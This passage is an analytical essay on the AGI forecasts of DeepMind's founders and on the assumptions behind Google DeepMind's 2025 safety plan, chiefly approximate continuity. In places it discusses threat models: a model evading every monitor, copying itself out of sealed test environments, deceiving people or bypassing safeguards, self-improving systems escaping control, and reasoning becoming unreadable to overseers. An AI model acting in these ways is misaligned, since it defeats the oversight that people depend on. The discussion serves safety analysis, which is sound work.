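The Davos range is a poor starting point, however. Hassabis said on the same stage that week that AGI had an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030, so a range that begins in 2031 leaves out half the possibilities. He was also forecasting a harder target. The definition he gave Kantrowitz included the physical skill of elite athletes, and "five to ten years" was his estimate for a system that met the whole definition. His July essay and the reports of the October interview define AGI by the cognitive abilities of the brain. Some of the four years may therefore come from a difference in what he was forecasting.

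The 50 per cent figure is a better guide, since it comes with a date. Hassabis gave 2030 in February 2025, stood by it in January 2026, and still had 2030 as his central estimate in May, when Axios reported that he now thought 2029 possible. In April Stebbings asked whether AGI was closer than he had thought. "Not really," he replied. He said he and Legg had predicted in 2010 that it would take about 20 years, and that they were pretty much on track. (He sounded less sure of this in Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), where he recalled that he "didn't know it could be done in my lifetime".)

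On this reading, the date he predicted stayed the same for well over a year, and nearly all the shortening up to May 2026 came from time passing. Between May and October, he moved the date about a year earlier.

Between January and October 2026, the near end of Hassabis's range moved about two years earlier and the far end about six, which narrowed the range from five years to one. That is a very precise forecast given that he wrote in July that "nobody in the world knows for sure" what would happen next.

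### The reasons he gives

Hassabis gave his fullest explanation at Stanford. He pointed to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and to their use of tools such as browsers and other software. He said these had become "genuinely useful in people's workflows" in 2026. Several advances had arrived sooner than he expected, and together they persuaded him to shorten his forecast. He also said that the leading labs could now see what extra work was needed.

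Hassabis gave a similar account in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), which attributed the shorter forecast to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He called the coming year of agents "a little bit like a practice run" for the more powerful systems to follow.

Useful agents are good evidence that the current approach is working, but weaker evidence for an earlier date. In Paris in February 2025, Hassabis predicted that agents would become useful within a year. They arrived roughly when he expected, which is a reason to keep his forecast rather than shorten it. The things that arrived early would justify a revision, but he didn't name them at Stanford. Agents are also weak evidence that AI can invent a theory or a game like Go, the ability he cited in Paris to explain why his forecast was longer than Amodei's.

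The reasons for the October revision are even thinner. 澎湃新闻 cites progress in drug design at Isomorphic Labs. In February 2026 Isomorphic reported that its design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of predicting how a drug-like molecule binds to a protein. That may matter a great deal for medicine, but the system is specialised, and Hassabis distinguishes such systems from general ones.

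The October forecast also brought him closer to Amodei, who said in Paris that a model with the ability of a Nobel laureate across many fields would probably exist in 2026 or 2027. At Davos, Amodei roughly kept to those dates but said he preferred Hassabis's timelines because the world needed the time. Hassabis agreed that a slower pace would be better, so his forecast has moved in a direction he says he does not want. But a short forecast helps any company that sells AI, as he knows. He told Kantrowitz that a company that really thought AGI was around the corner would hardly bother with advertising, and at Stanford he said he suspected that some of his peers' messages were related to raising money.

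### As many missing ideas as before

Hassabis's estimate of how many breakthroughs may be missing did not fall as his forecast date for AGI moved closer. At Davos in January, he said "one or two". In late May, after he had settled on 2030 plus or minus a year, Aperture reported that he still saw a 50% chance that AGI needed one or two more, though he may have thought this slightly less likely than in January. In October, 24matins still mentioned unsolved limits.

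Hassabis's even odds that a breakthrough is missing are hard to reconcile with a one-year window for AGI. If nothing fundamental is missing, labs might reach AGI by improving what they have, perhaps by 2028. If something is missing, somebody must think of it, show that it works at scale, and build it into a model that takes months to train. Unless that happens quickly, the forecast should have two peaks several years apart. A window of 2028 to 2029 makes sense only if Hassabis thinks a missing breakthrough would add a year or so, or if the window assumes nothing is missing.

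There are precedents for both a short delay and a long one. ChatGPT came out more than five years after the transformer, and work on hierarchical planning goes back at least to the early 1990s. But the gap in reasoning mostly closed in about a year, and labs now have far more researchers and computing power than in 2017. Hassabis also told the Davos audience that world models and continual learning would have to be cracked "if self-improvement doesn't deliver the goods on its own", so he thinks AI research done by AI might make up for a missing idea.

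Hassabis's count of missing breakthroughs has not changed, so his shorter forecast can't be read as a sign that the known gaps are closing. He expects the same obstacles to take less time to overcome. His forecast can be tested fairly soon, because a new technique would have to be working in large models by about 2028 to be part of an AGI that arrives by the end of 2029. If no lab has a reliable method of continual learning by then, either the forecast was too early or the method was never necessary.

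### "Foothills of the singularity"

Writers on technology use "the singularity" to mean a point when machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can predict what comes next. In January 2026, according to Stellar Moments, Hassabis called Elon Musk's talk of a singularity "very premature". Four months later he closed Google's developer conference by saying that people would look back on this time and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

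Levin, Stanford's president, asked him a few days later what he had meant. Hassabis said he used the word for the period around the arrival of AGI, which would change life enough to amount to a new human era. The foothills were the beginning of that period, with a lot of work still to do. He wanted to say this publicly because he thought society did not have long to prepare. His definition is milder than the usual one because it doesn't include machines improving themselves at a runaway pace, but his tone had still clearly changed since January.

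### Ten times the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed

He also told Stebbings in April, and has repeated since, that AGI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. He means the change will take about a decade instead of a century. At Stanford he multiplied the two numbers to get a hundred, which he said was probably an underestimate. The hundred is a rate, since ten times as much change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much per year.

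He has not said what he is measuring, so any calculation can only illustrate the figure. Suppose the Industrial Revolution doubled output per person in a century, a gain of 100 per cent. Ten times that gain is 1,000 per cent, which would make output per person eleven times what it was at the start. Reaching that level in a decade would take growth of about 27 per cent every year. No economy has kept that up for ten years, but growth at that constant rate would be smooth, with no sudden jump in any one year.

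Both phrases describe how big the change will be and how many years it will take. Neither predicts that capability will jump relative to computing power and research effort, which is the only kind of jump DeepMind's safety plan rules out. If labs spend ten times as much each year and their models improve in proportion, society may go through a century's change in a decade without such a jump. Capability may also rise steadily while its effects come suddenly, for example when an agent becomes just reliable enough for a company to stop checking its work.

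In October, Hassabis came closer to predicting a leap. Discussing drug research, he compared scientific progress to systems that improve slowly and then jump sharply, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua. But he was talking about progress in biology over time, not about what a lab gets for a given amount of computing power.

### The July essay and its standards body

On 14 July 2026, three weeks before he handed over the running of the lab, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on what to do in the time left before AGI, which he writes is "probably only a few short years away". He argues that people can solve the technical risks if they have enough time, but that companies and countries are racing each other and the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. The dangers he lists are cyberattacks first, then biological and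 nuclear threats, and later the difficulty of keeping control of AI systems that improve themselves.

He proposes that the United States set up a standards body to test the most capable models. It would be based on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, and would be funded by the industry and supervised by a government agency. The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that passed them would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of where it was made or whether it was openly released. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

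At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Labs would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process was shown to work, labs would need to pass the tests to sell a frontier model in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

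In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year and had already discussed it with the Trump administration, the heads of other labs and European officials. The matter was urgent partly because an export-control order in June had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis also warned that within 18 months, open models that no government controls could have dangerous capabilities.

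An obvious weakness of the plan is that the industry would pay for its own examiner. To address this, Hassabis proposes a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The timing of the review is a harder problem, because it comes shortly before release and so would not cover a model that a lab keeps for itself and uses to do AI research. Yet Hassabis says self-improving systems are among the things that will need the strongest safeguards.

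According to Internetua, Google DeepMind had founded a DeepMind Institute by October to work on safety standards, and the 30-day review was among its first initiatives. Hassabis was more guarded about legislation. He told Cohen that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better. Kanchwala mentions this alongside a report from a summit in Dublin the week before, where Hassabis had warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their standards.

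## The other cofounders: Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman

Hassabis has brought his date for AGI forward, while Shane Legg has kept the same one for well over a decade. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, has lately said more about jobs and who will control AI. In 2015, when all three still worked at DeepMind, they agreed in outline, writing in *General Purpose Learning Machines* that AI was "set to make a whole lot more progress" and that everybody should think seriously about its safety.

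### Legg's even odds on 2028

Legg gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. He told Patel in October 2023 that he first formed his view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. Legg reasoned that this growth would make any algorithm that could use both at scale increasingly valuable, so researchers would probably find one. A better algorithm would make chips and data more valuable, which would attract investment. He also worked out from the trends that in the 2020s developers would be able to train a model on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he expected that "big things would start to happen" then.

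Legg was right about the conditions. The last step of his argument, from a lifetime's worth of data to AGI, is weak because people become generally intelligent on much less data. He attributes this partly to a kind of memory that the models lack.

In 2011 he put his forecast in mathematical form in a blog post, which Patel read back to him. It was a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming no nuclear war or similar disaster. A log-normal curve climbs quickly to its most likely date, the mode, and then falls away slowly, so the late possibilities pull the average beyond the peak. If the logarithm of the waiting time has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

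mode = e^(μ − σ²), median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Counting from 2011, the mode is 14 years and the mean is 17. The mean divided by the mode is e^(3σ²/2) = 17/14, so σ is about 0.36 and the median is about 16 years. That puts the 50% point at about 2027, slightly before the date he usually gives.

In September 2026 Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to say AGI had arrived, and that he still saw a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, says he was responding to OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who had both said, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that AGI was here. Legg doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

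But the 2011 curve no longer gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2028. It put about 48 per cent of the probability before September 2026 and about 15 per cent between then and the end of 2028. Once the first period has passed without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the second is 15 out of the remaining 52, or roughly 30 per cent. By staying at 50 per cent, Legg has become more confident about the near future than his old forecast implies.

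Legg told Patel that he expects someone to say in 2029 that he was wrong. He pointed out that one miss would not prove this, because he had only given a 50 per cent chance.

### From minimal AGI to superintelligence

In the December 2025 Google DeepMind podcast, Legg said minimal AGI could be one year away or five, and guessed about two. He expected full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, to follow three to six years after that, and within a decade. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would arrive between 2031 and 2034.

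He explained the gap by saying that building a system that does what people typically do shows that its developers understand ordinary cognition, but not that they know "all the recipes and algorithms" behind a new theory in physics or a great symphony.

Legg is sure that human intelligence is not the upper limit, and he argues this from hardware:

| | Human brain | Large data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
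| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about a million |
| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres a second | 300,000 kilometres a second | 10 million |

This is a good argument that the ceiling is high, but it doesn't show how soon machines will get near it. Data centres had all four advantages in 2025, and the models running in them still couldn't learn a new job the way a new employee does. Legg treats the speed as an open question. He also thinks some tasks may be so computationally hard that even a superintelligence would not be much better at them than people are.

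Legg doubts that anyone could stop at human-level AI, given the competition between companies and countries, so he wants a system's ethics to improve along with its intelligence. He calls his approach "system two safety", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thinking. Before acting, the system would reason through its options, their consequences and the principles its developers gave it, and people would check that reasoning. Patel objected that a model understands many ethical systems, including Mao's, and asked what would make it follow the right one. Legg answered that developers would have to specify the principles and keep checking, which offers little assurance that the model would follow them.

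The checking also needs reasoning that people can read. In September 2026 Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of DeepMind wrote that Astra showed a worrying decline in the readability of its reasoning, according to 凤凰网. Legg told the *Financial Times* that safety must keep up with capabilities. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg called Amodei's proposal to slow the release of frontier models without pausing development "worth considering".

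### Whether anything fundamental is missing

"I don't see any big blockers," Legg told Patel in 2023. His confidence goes back to the theory he worked on as a student. His collaborator Marcus Hutter had described AIXI, an ideal agent that has two parts. The first is a perfect predictor, due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, which gives a sequence x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

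Short programs count for more, so the predictor favours simple explanations of what it has seen. The second part uses those predictions to search for the actions that will earn the most reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because nobody can compute M. But Legg sees foundation models as very good sequence predictors, and if prediction is the hard part, developers have "solved a lot of the problem already", though they still have to add search and a goal.

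The comparison fails on memory, because AIXI takes into account everything it has observed, while a language model uses only its context window and whatever training left in its weights. Legg told Patel that language models lack something between the two. Like Hassabis, he compared the context window to working memory, and he compared the weights to the cortex, which changes slowly. People also have episodic memory, which lets them hear a name once and remember it the next day. He thought a machine would need a change of architecture to do the same, because learning particular facts quickly and learning general patterns slowly are different problems.

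By December 2025 he could sketch a solution in which the system would put new information in a searchable store and a second process would gradually train it into the underlying model. He thought the right kind of data might be enough for visual reasoning. He did not claim that bigger models would fix everything.

In 2023 he also said that models would not go beyond blending their training data until they had powerful search. His example was AlphaGo's move 37. The program's network rated the move unlikely but plausible, and search showed that it was very good. He also wanted models to reason step by step instead of giving their first answer. Labs have since trained models to do much of this without a new kind of network, which supports his view that the remaining gaps are ordinary research problems. But memory was on his list of gaps in 2023, and continual learning was still on it two years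 later.

In September 2026, Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI that do not represent Google's official view. In the launch essay, which Constantin quotes, they conceded that current systems fail at some basic tasks, but wrote, "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". A French report, *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026), adds that they thought AI still lacked consistency and creativity.

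### Does a graded scale make a gradual arrival?

Under Legg's definitions, full AGI can't arrive before minimal AGI, because a system that can do everything the most gifted people can do can also do what people typically do. But both could arrive at the same time, if a system went from failing Legg's test to matching Einstein in one step. The gap of three to six years between them is a forecast, and his levels are not evidence for it.

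Under Legg's test for minimal AGI, a system has to match typical people on every task, so it passes on the day it closes its last gap. By then it will have been far ahead of people at most other things for years. The last gap might be as small as counting lines in a diagram, and the world would look much the same the day after. Legg calls minimal AGI an important point in history but says it doesn't necessarily revolutionise the world.

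Averages also hide jumps. Suppose a thousand separate abilities each jump from useless to human-level overnight, on dates spread evenly over ten years. Their average score would rise steadily, because only about two abilities would jump each week.

A scale based on human skill doesn't determine the pace of progress either. Chess programs took about three decades to go from club level to beating the world champion in 1997. In Go, a leading professional gave a strong program a four-stone head start in 2013, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol three years later. AlphaGo had a new method and much more hardware, so the dates alone don't settle whether it was a jump relative to what DeepMind put in.

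Legg does have some evidence for a gradual arrival. He said in 2025 that measurements were improving in many of AI's weak areas, and that AI was still below human level on a long tail of tasks. He suggests that these are separate problems when he says that the remedy depends on the issue, and if they are, developers will solve them at different times. But if many of them have one cause, such as the inability to learn on the job, a single good idea could solve them all at once. The unevenness he describes fits both possibilities.

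He expects the economic effects to come gradually in any case. Over the next few years, he said, AI would go from a useful tool to doing a substantial share of the work, faster in some fields than others. A software project that used to need 100 engineers might need 20. Plumbers' jobs would be safe for longer, since robots would first have to become both capable and cheap. His rule of thumb is that AI will be able to do at least part of any job that a person can do entirely over the internet with a laptop.

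Legg also co-authored the 2025 safety plan by Shah and colleagues, which makes him the clearest link between the founders' interviews and the lab's written assumptions. Co-authorship is good evidence that he finds those assumptions reasonable to plan on. But it would be a mistake to read them into his interviews, where he talks about years and lists of gaps, because the plan's assumption about jumps is not about calendar time.

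### Suleyman, from outside the lab

Suleyman does not speak for Google DeepMind. He moved from DeepMind to Google in 2019, left in 2022 to found the start-up Inflection AI, and since 2024 has run Microsoft AI, which competes with Google DeepMind.

He has also preferred a different milestone. In the December podcast, the host, Hannah Fry, asked Legg about Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million, without naming Suleyman. Legg called it a very economic and quite narrow way of looking at the matter. He said many people would fail it, and a trading program that could do nothing else might pass.

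Suleyman had said that AI would take over white-collar work within 18 months. According to Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, he softened that claim in June. He said AI would automate the mundane tasks over that period, up to the end of 2027, without replacing the jobs.

He did not retreat on the technology. Llopart (2026), in *Microsoft AI asegura que la superinteligencia está cerca*, reported an interview published the same day in which Suleyman said superintelligence was near and would change people's work without eliminating their jobs. He would be unlikely to say that if he thought AI progress was slowing, so his retreat makes more sense as a judgement about how companies will use AI. "Near" is also much harder to check than "18 months". Both messages suit Microsoft, which sells AI assistants to the employers of office workers, though Okemwa reported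 in the same article that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted companies to treat AI agents like employees.

By autumn Suleyman's warnings had become much starker. In September Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) reported his fear of a new kind of being that competes with people. TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* quoted him calling for an "urgent public debate" and warning of a "catastrophic threat to human civilization". He also argued that treating AI as if it were conscious could be a huge mistake. Legg is less certain. He doesn't think the systems of 2025 were conscious, but when he described a future robot with memory and senses to leading experts, they disagreed about whether it would be conscious, and none was sure.

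In November, Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, according to *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026), which also noted that Microsoft was still racing towards the frontier and putting AI agents into Windows 11. His warning implies that he thinks AI could improve itself well enough to do harm, but it isn't an estimate of how fast that improvement would be.

### Where the three agree and differ

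Hassabis and Legg both put learning after training high on the list of what AI lacks. Hassabis gives even odds that AGI needs one or two more big ideas, while Legg sees clear paths forward. Part of this difference comes from their targets. Legg is confident about matching what people typically do, but he allows that the rest of human ability, which Hassabis includes in AGI, may need methods nobody has yet. They also seem to disagree about whether the method for continual learning is already in sight. A lab could settle that by making something like Legg's sketch work in a large model without destroying what the model already knows. If superintelligence is as near as Suleyman says, there is little time for a discovery on the scale of the transformer, though he may think one will come quickly.

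Hassabis worries more than Legg about missing ideas, but he now has the shorter forecast. In October 2026 he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, and his definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI. Legg gives only even odds that minimal AGI, a lower milestone, will arrive by the end of 2028, and his figures from December 2025 put full AGI two to six years later than Hassabis does. Legg may have moved that date earlier since. The essay he signed with Hassabis in September uses Hassabis's higher definition of AGI and describes the remaining gaps as nearly closed, but the only forecast Legg is reported to have repeated that month is the one for minimal AGI.

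The founders have said much less about jumps than about dates. They come closest to the subject in their shared worry about AI that improves itself. In the launch essay, Hassabis, Legg and Manyika wrote of "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems", and much the same danger makes Suleyman nervous. Progress from self-improvement could be very fast in calendar time without any jump relative to inputs, if the AI's own research counts as an input.

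## The 2025 safety paper: progress without large jumps

The founders rarely talk about jumps in AI progress, but the lab's safety planning depends on there being no large ones. Shah and colleagues set out that planning in an April 2025 paper. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu are not among its 30 authors.

Shah and colleagues' paper deals with severe harm, which they define as an incident big enough to significantly harm humanity. For ordinary risks, they recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and fixing them, but that is too late if the first incident could be a catastrophe. Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule it out by calculation beforehand. A lab preparing for AI systems nobody has built yet is in a similar position and has to assume something about how those systems will come about, and Shah and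 colleagues make five such assumptions.

| Assumption | What they assume | What follows for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm continuation | developers will keep building the most capable AI by today's broad methods | safety measures should fit those methods |
| No human ceiling | AI will not stop improving once it matches the best people | people can't check its work unaided, so AI has to help them |
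| Uncertain timelines | nobody knows when Exceptional AGI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030 | measures must be ready to use at short notice |
| Accelerating improvement | AI that does research could plausibly speed up its own progress | safety research may have to speed up too |
| Approximate continuity | general abilities will not make large jumps relative to inputs | developers can test and correct the plan as models improve |

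Chess offers simple evidence that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3,643, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882, so the program should score 98.8 per cent against that player. Shah and colleagues also looked for a principled reason why more general systems would stall at human level, and found none. Systems that surpass people are harder to supervise. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave the example of AlphaGo's move 37. Even expert Go players did not realise how good the move was when the program played it. One remedy the researchers are working on is to have two copies of a model point out to a human judge the flaws in each other's answers.

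### Safety measures that can be ready at any time

Shah and colleagues call Exceptional AGI by 2030 plausible but give no probability, and they argue mostly from the disagreement among forecasts. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution from 2052 to 2040 in two years. A study of 95 older predictions found that experts contradicted one another and that their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

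The lab therefore wants an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures that it could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary. Examples are training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its outputs and limiting who can use it, all of which fit the way the lab already trains and releases models. The plan leaves out research that might take many years but give stronger guarantees, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI. Shah and colleagues think that research is worth funding, but not as a frontier developer's main line of defence. A half-finished theory would be little use if Exceptional AGI arrived in 2029, but if it takes until 2045, the lab will have given less attention to work that had time to produce results.

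In the announcement, Dragan and colleagues wrote that AGI "could be here within the coming years", but they defined AGI there as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. That is a much lower bar than Exceptional AGI, so the two documents shouldn't be read as one forecast.

### What counts as the current paradigm

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as one in which developers scale up computing power and data, use learning and search to turn those into abilities, and invent algorithms that make the process more efficient. The definition covers language models, AlphaGo's combination of neural networks and tree search, and agents built by giving a model tools and a surrounding program.

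This paradigm is very broad. Shah and colleagues contrast it with systems that make little use of learning, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules people wrote by hand, and with uploading human minds to computers. They count the move from earlier language networks to transformers as a radical technical change within the paradigm, so a lab could replace the transformer with something better and still satisfy the assumption.

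Two developments would falsify it. The first is a wall, meaning that progress becomes very slow before AI is capable enough to cause severe harm. Most of the evidence against a wall concerns inputs. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, faster than solar capacity (1.5-fold), mobile phone adoption (twofold) or genome sequencing (3.3-fold) at their peaks. Algorithms also improved, halving the computation language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Multiplying the two rates implies that effective computing power grew roughly elevenfold a year.

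Shah and colleagues rely on a 2024 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues to assess whether this can last. The analysis considers a training run in 2030 that uses 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. The run would need the equivalent of about 100 million Nvidia H100 chips and a data centre campus drawing between one and five gigawatts. Sevilla and colleagues judged that neither requirement would prevent it, nor would a shortage of data or the minimum time signals need to pass through a very large network. The run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but companies have an enormous incentive to pay for automation because wages make up more than half of the world's economic output.

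All this shows that inputs can keep growing. The plan also depends on more inputs continuing to produce better AI, and Shah and colleagues have little evidence for this beyond the track record. They say it would be surprising if the pattern stopped, but that it could.

The other development that would falsify their view is a paradigm shift, in which a new approach replaces the current one. They think this is unlikely because companies have committed so much money to current methods, a large workforce has trained in them, and no mature alternative is nearly as promising. But they acknowledge that the reward for finding a cheaper method grows as frontier models become more expensive.

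If progress stalls, much of the lab's safety research would lose its purpose, but there would also be much less danger. After a paradigm shift, the danger would remain and many of the plans would no longer apply, so the lab would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach.

A commenter introducing *rohin shah on agi safety*, an online discussion of a later interview with Shah, worries about a case between these. If language models are limited in some basic way, AI may have to change before it becomes dangerous, and success with the present kind could give false comfort. Shah's answer in the interview is to plan only a limited time ahead, usually between three months and five years. The team tries to foresee the problems of that period and prepare for them. If it isn't ready, its options include slowing down, pausing or going to governments. This approach is reasonable as long as a change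 in how AI works becomes visible well before the new kind of AI becomes dangerous.

### What approximate continuity permits

Approximate continuity is the assumption that general AI abilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, relative to computing power, research effort and data, however fast those inputs grow.

Shah and colleagues' method depends on continuity. The lab tries a safety measure on today's model, sees where it fails and improves it before the next, somewhat stronger model arrives. This works if the next model's problems already show up in a milder form in the current one. If one training run took AI from a chatbot to a system that could get past every monitor, the monitors would get their first proper test when failure mattered most. Continuity also lets the lab limit what it prepares for. It can strengthen its sealed test environments before any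 model can copy itself out of one, and put off problems that only much more powerful systems would pose.

Shah and colleagues still want foresight, but they think extending current trends is good enough. To do that, a lab has to know what its present models can do, which is harder than it sounds. They think releasing models in stages helps, because millions of users will probably find abilities that the company's own tests missed.

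They do allow for surprises, provided these are limited in size, frequency and breadth. A model should not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. A smaller leap is acceptable because the harms they worry about involve complicated plans in which every part has to work. Surprises must also be rare enough for the lab to mount an emergency effort for each one, since less predictable progress requires wider and more expensive safety margins. Finally, a surprise should affect one narrow ability, not all of them at once. A model that suddenly became excellent at finding flaws in software might still be unable to organise an attack that lasts for weeks.

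Shah, who heads the lab's AGI safety and alignment team, described how this works in practice in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, stressing that he was giving his own opinions. The lab's tests for dangerous abilities trigger an alarm well below the level it considers dangerous. If last month's model didn't trigger the alarm, little can have changed since, so the lab can release a new model without waiting to test it again. This would be reckless without continuity, because a single jump in ability could take a model past both the alarm and the dangerous level.

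Shah made an exception for how models behave. In a conversation recorded in December 2025, the host, Wiblin, asked whether the next model might turn out to be far more capable or "way more unexpectedly evil" than the last. Shah thought a large jump in capability was pretty unlikely. But a model's behaviour depends on the details of the last stage of training, where small changes can have big effects, so he wants the lab to test for bad tendencies before it releases any model. Approximate continuity is about what models are able to do, and two models of almost equal ability can be inclined to behave very differently.

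### Smooth in inputs, fast on the calendar

A simple example separates the two kinds of speed. Suppose that capability C rises by one point every time inputs I grow tenfold:

C = log₁₀(I)

At first inputs take two years to grow tenfold. Later, after AI has taken over much of the research, they take three months.

| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Time for inputs to grow tenfold | 2 years | 3 months |
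| Growth in inputs over a year | about 3.2 times | 10,000 times |
| Capability gained per tenfold increase in inputs | 1 point | 1 point |
| Capability gained per year | 0.5 points | 4 points |

Progress is eight times as fast in the later period, and an outside observer might call it an explosion. Approximate continuity still holds, because each tenfold increase in inputs produces the same amount of progress as before.

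The assumption can also fail when progress is slower than that. If inputs took two years to grow tenfold and capability rose by four points instead of the one the trend predicted, the yearly gain would be two points, half that of the later period in the table. Shah and colleagues would still count this as a jump, because capability would have risen four times as much as predicted for that growth in inputs.

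They apply this reasoning to the case that worries them most, AI that does machine-learning research as well as a human expert. They think such a system could well cause a sudden leap in capability when measured against calendar time. But the leap would come from added research effort, which is an input, so they expect capability to stay on its trend relative to inputs. Shah repeated the argument on 80,000 Hours. In an intelligence explosion, he expects a huge increase in labour, and probably in computing power, with progress remaining "pretty smooth and gradual" relative to both.

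The argument works only if AI's research counts as effort. Someone who counted only chips and human employees would see a jump. Because there is no agreed way to convert an AI's work into researcher-hours, a defender of approximate continuity could always say after a surprising advance that the AI had put in more effort than people realised. The assumption is therefore hardest to test when AI does most of the research, a period it was partly meant to cover.

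If the safety team tests a new model after every half point of progress, it has a year between tests in the early period and about six and a half weeks in the later one. In the later period, a two-month test would finish after the next model had appeared. Shah and colleagues accept this, and say that AI will have to do much of the safety work too, so that safety effort rises along with capability. But continuous progress doesn't guarantee this, because somebody has to decide to use the extra AI labour for safety.

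The distinction between continuity over time and continuity over learning effort predates the paper. It appears in *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on how the idea of continuity divides AI safety researchers. The essay uses the example of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, whose advance looks much less like a jump when plotted against learning effort. It also includes the warning that "continuity does not imply safety". Samuel Albanie, a core contributor to the 2025 paper, discussed continuity and acceleration as a single topic in a July interview about it on the podcast AXRP (2025).

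### Large jumps in other technologies

The first evidence for continuity comes from outside AI. When thousands of researchers and billions of dollars go into improving something, the work tends to split into many smaller problems. Some of these depend on one another, so solving one makes another the bottleneck. Others can substitute for one another, so overall progress is the sum of many contributions, whose surprises partly cancel out. Researchers also tend to pick the easy gains first, which makes a single transforming insight harder to find later.

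The cancelling out is weaker than it may seem. If overall progress is the average of n contributions, each with variance σ² and with correlation ρ between any two of them, then

variance of the average = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 contributions are independent, their correlation ρ is zero and the typical surprise in their average is a tenth of that in one contribution. If ρ is 0.25, the typical surprise in the average is about half of that in one contribution, and adding more contributions hardly reduces it. Shah and colleagues say only that they expect progress on different problems to be "at least partially decorrelated". The correlation may be considerable, because one new training method can improve coding, mathematics and planning together.

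They check the argument against history using work by Grace and colleagues, who searched for sudden leaps on measures that people were trying to improve and found several that equalled more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The first atomic bomb, which released thousands of times as much energy for its weight as conventional explosives, is the sort of leap they were looking for. Given how widely they had searched, Grace concluded that such leaps are rare. She also found the usual arguments for treating AI as an exception unconvincing, though she did not think this settled the matter.

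The finding is a fair reason not to expect a jump. It is a weaker reason to plan as if none will happen, because a plan to prevent severe harm might need to fail only once for that harm to occur. The atomic bomb also came from a new physical principle. Shah and colleagues concede that history is a poor guide if a large enough paradigm shift gives researchers an entirely new set of problems.

### How predictable broad benchmarks have been

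In their April 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues then turn to evidence from AI itself, most of which concerns how language models improve with the computation used to train them. In three studies, researchers tried to predict scores on broad tests from the size of the training run.

Owen (2024) studied benchmarks that combine many tasks, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. When Owen extended the trend to ten times more computation, the predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error rate across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using 20 times less computation than the model itself needed. Ruan and colleagues (2024) analysed eight standard benchmarks across many families of models and found that three underlying factors explained the scores well. The largest factor rose smoothly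 as computation grew 100,000-fold, which suggests that something like general competence also rises smoothly with computation.

These results support the idea that general ability doesn't increase in large jumps, but they differ in how far they support predictability. An error of 20 points means that a model expected to score 50 per cent might score 30 or 70, a difference that would matter a great deal to a lab testing for dangerous skills.

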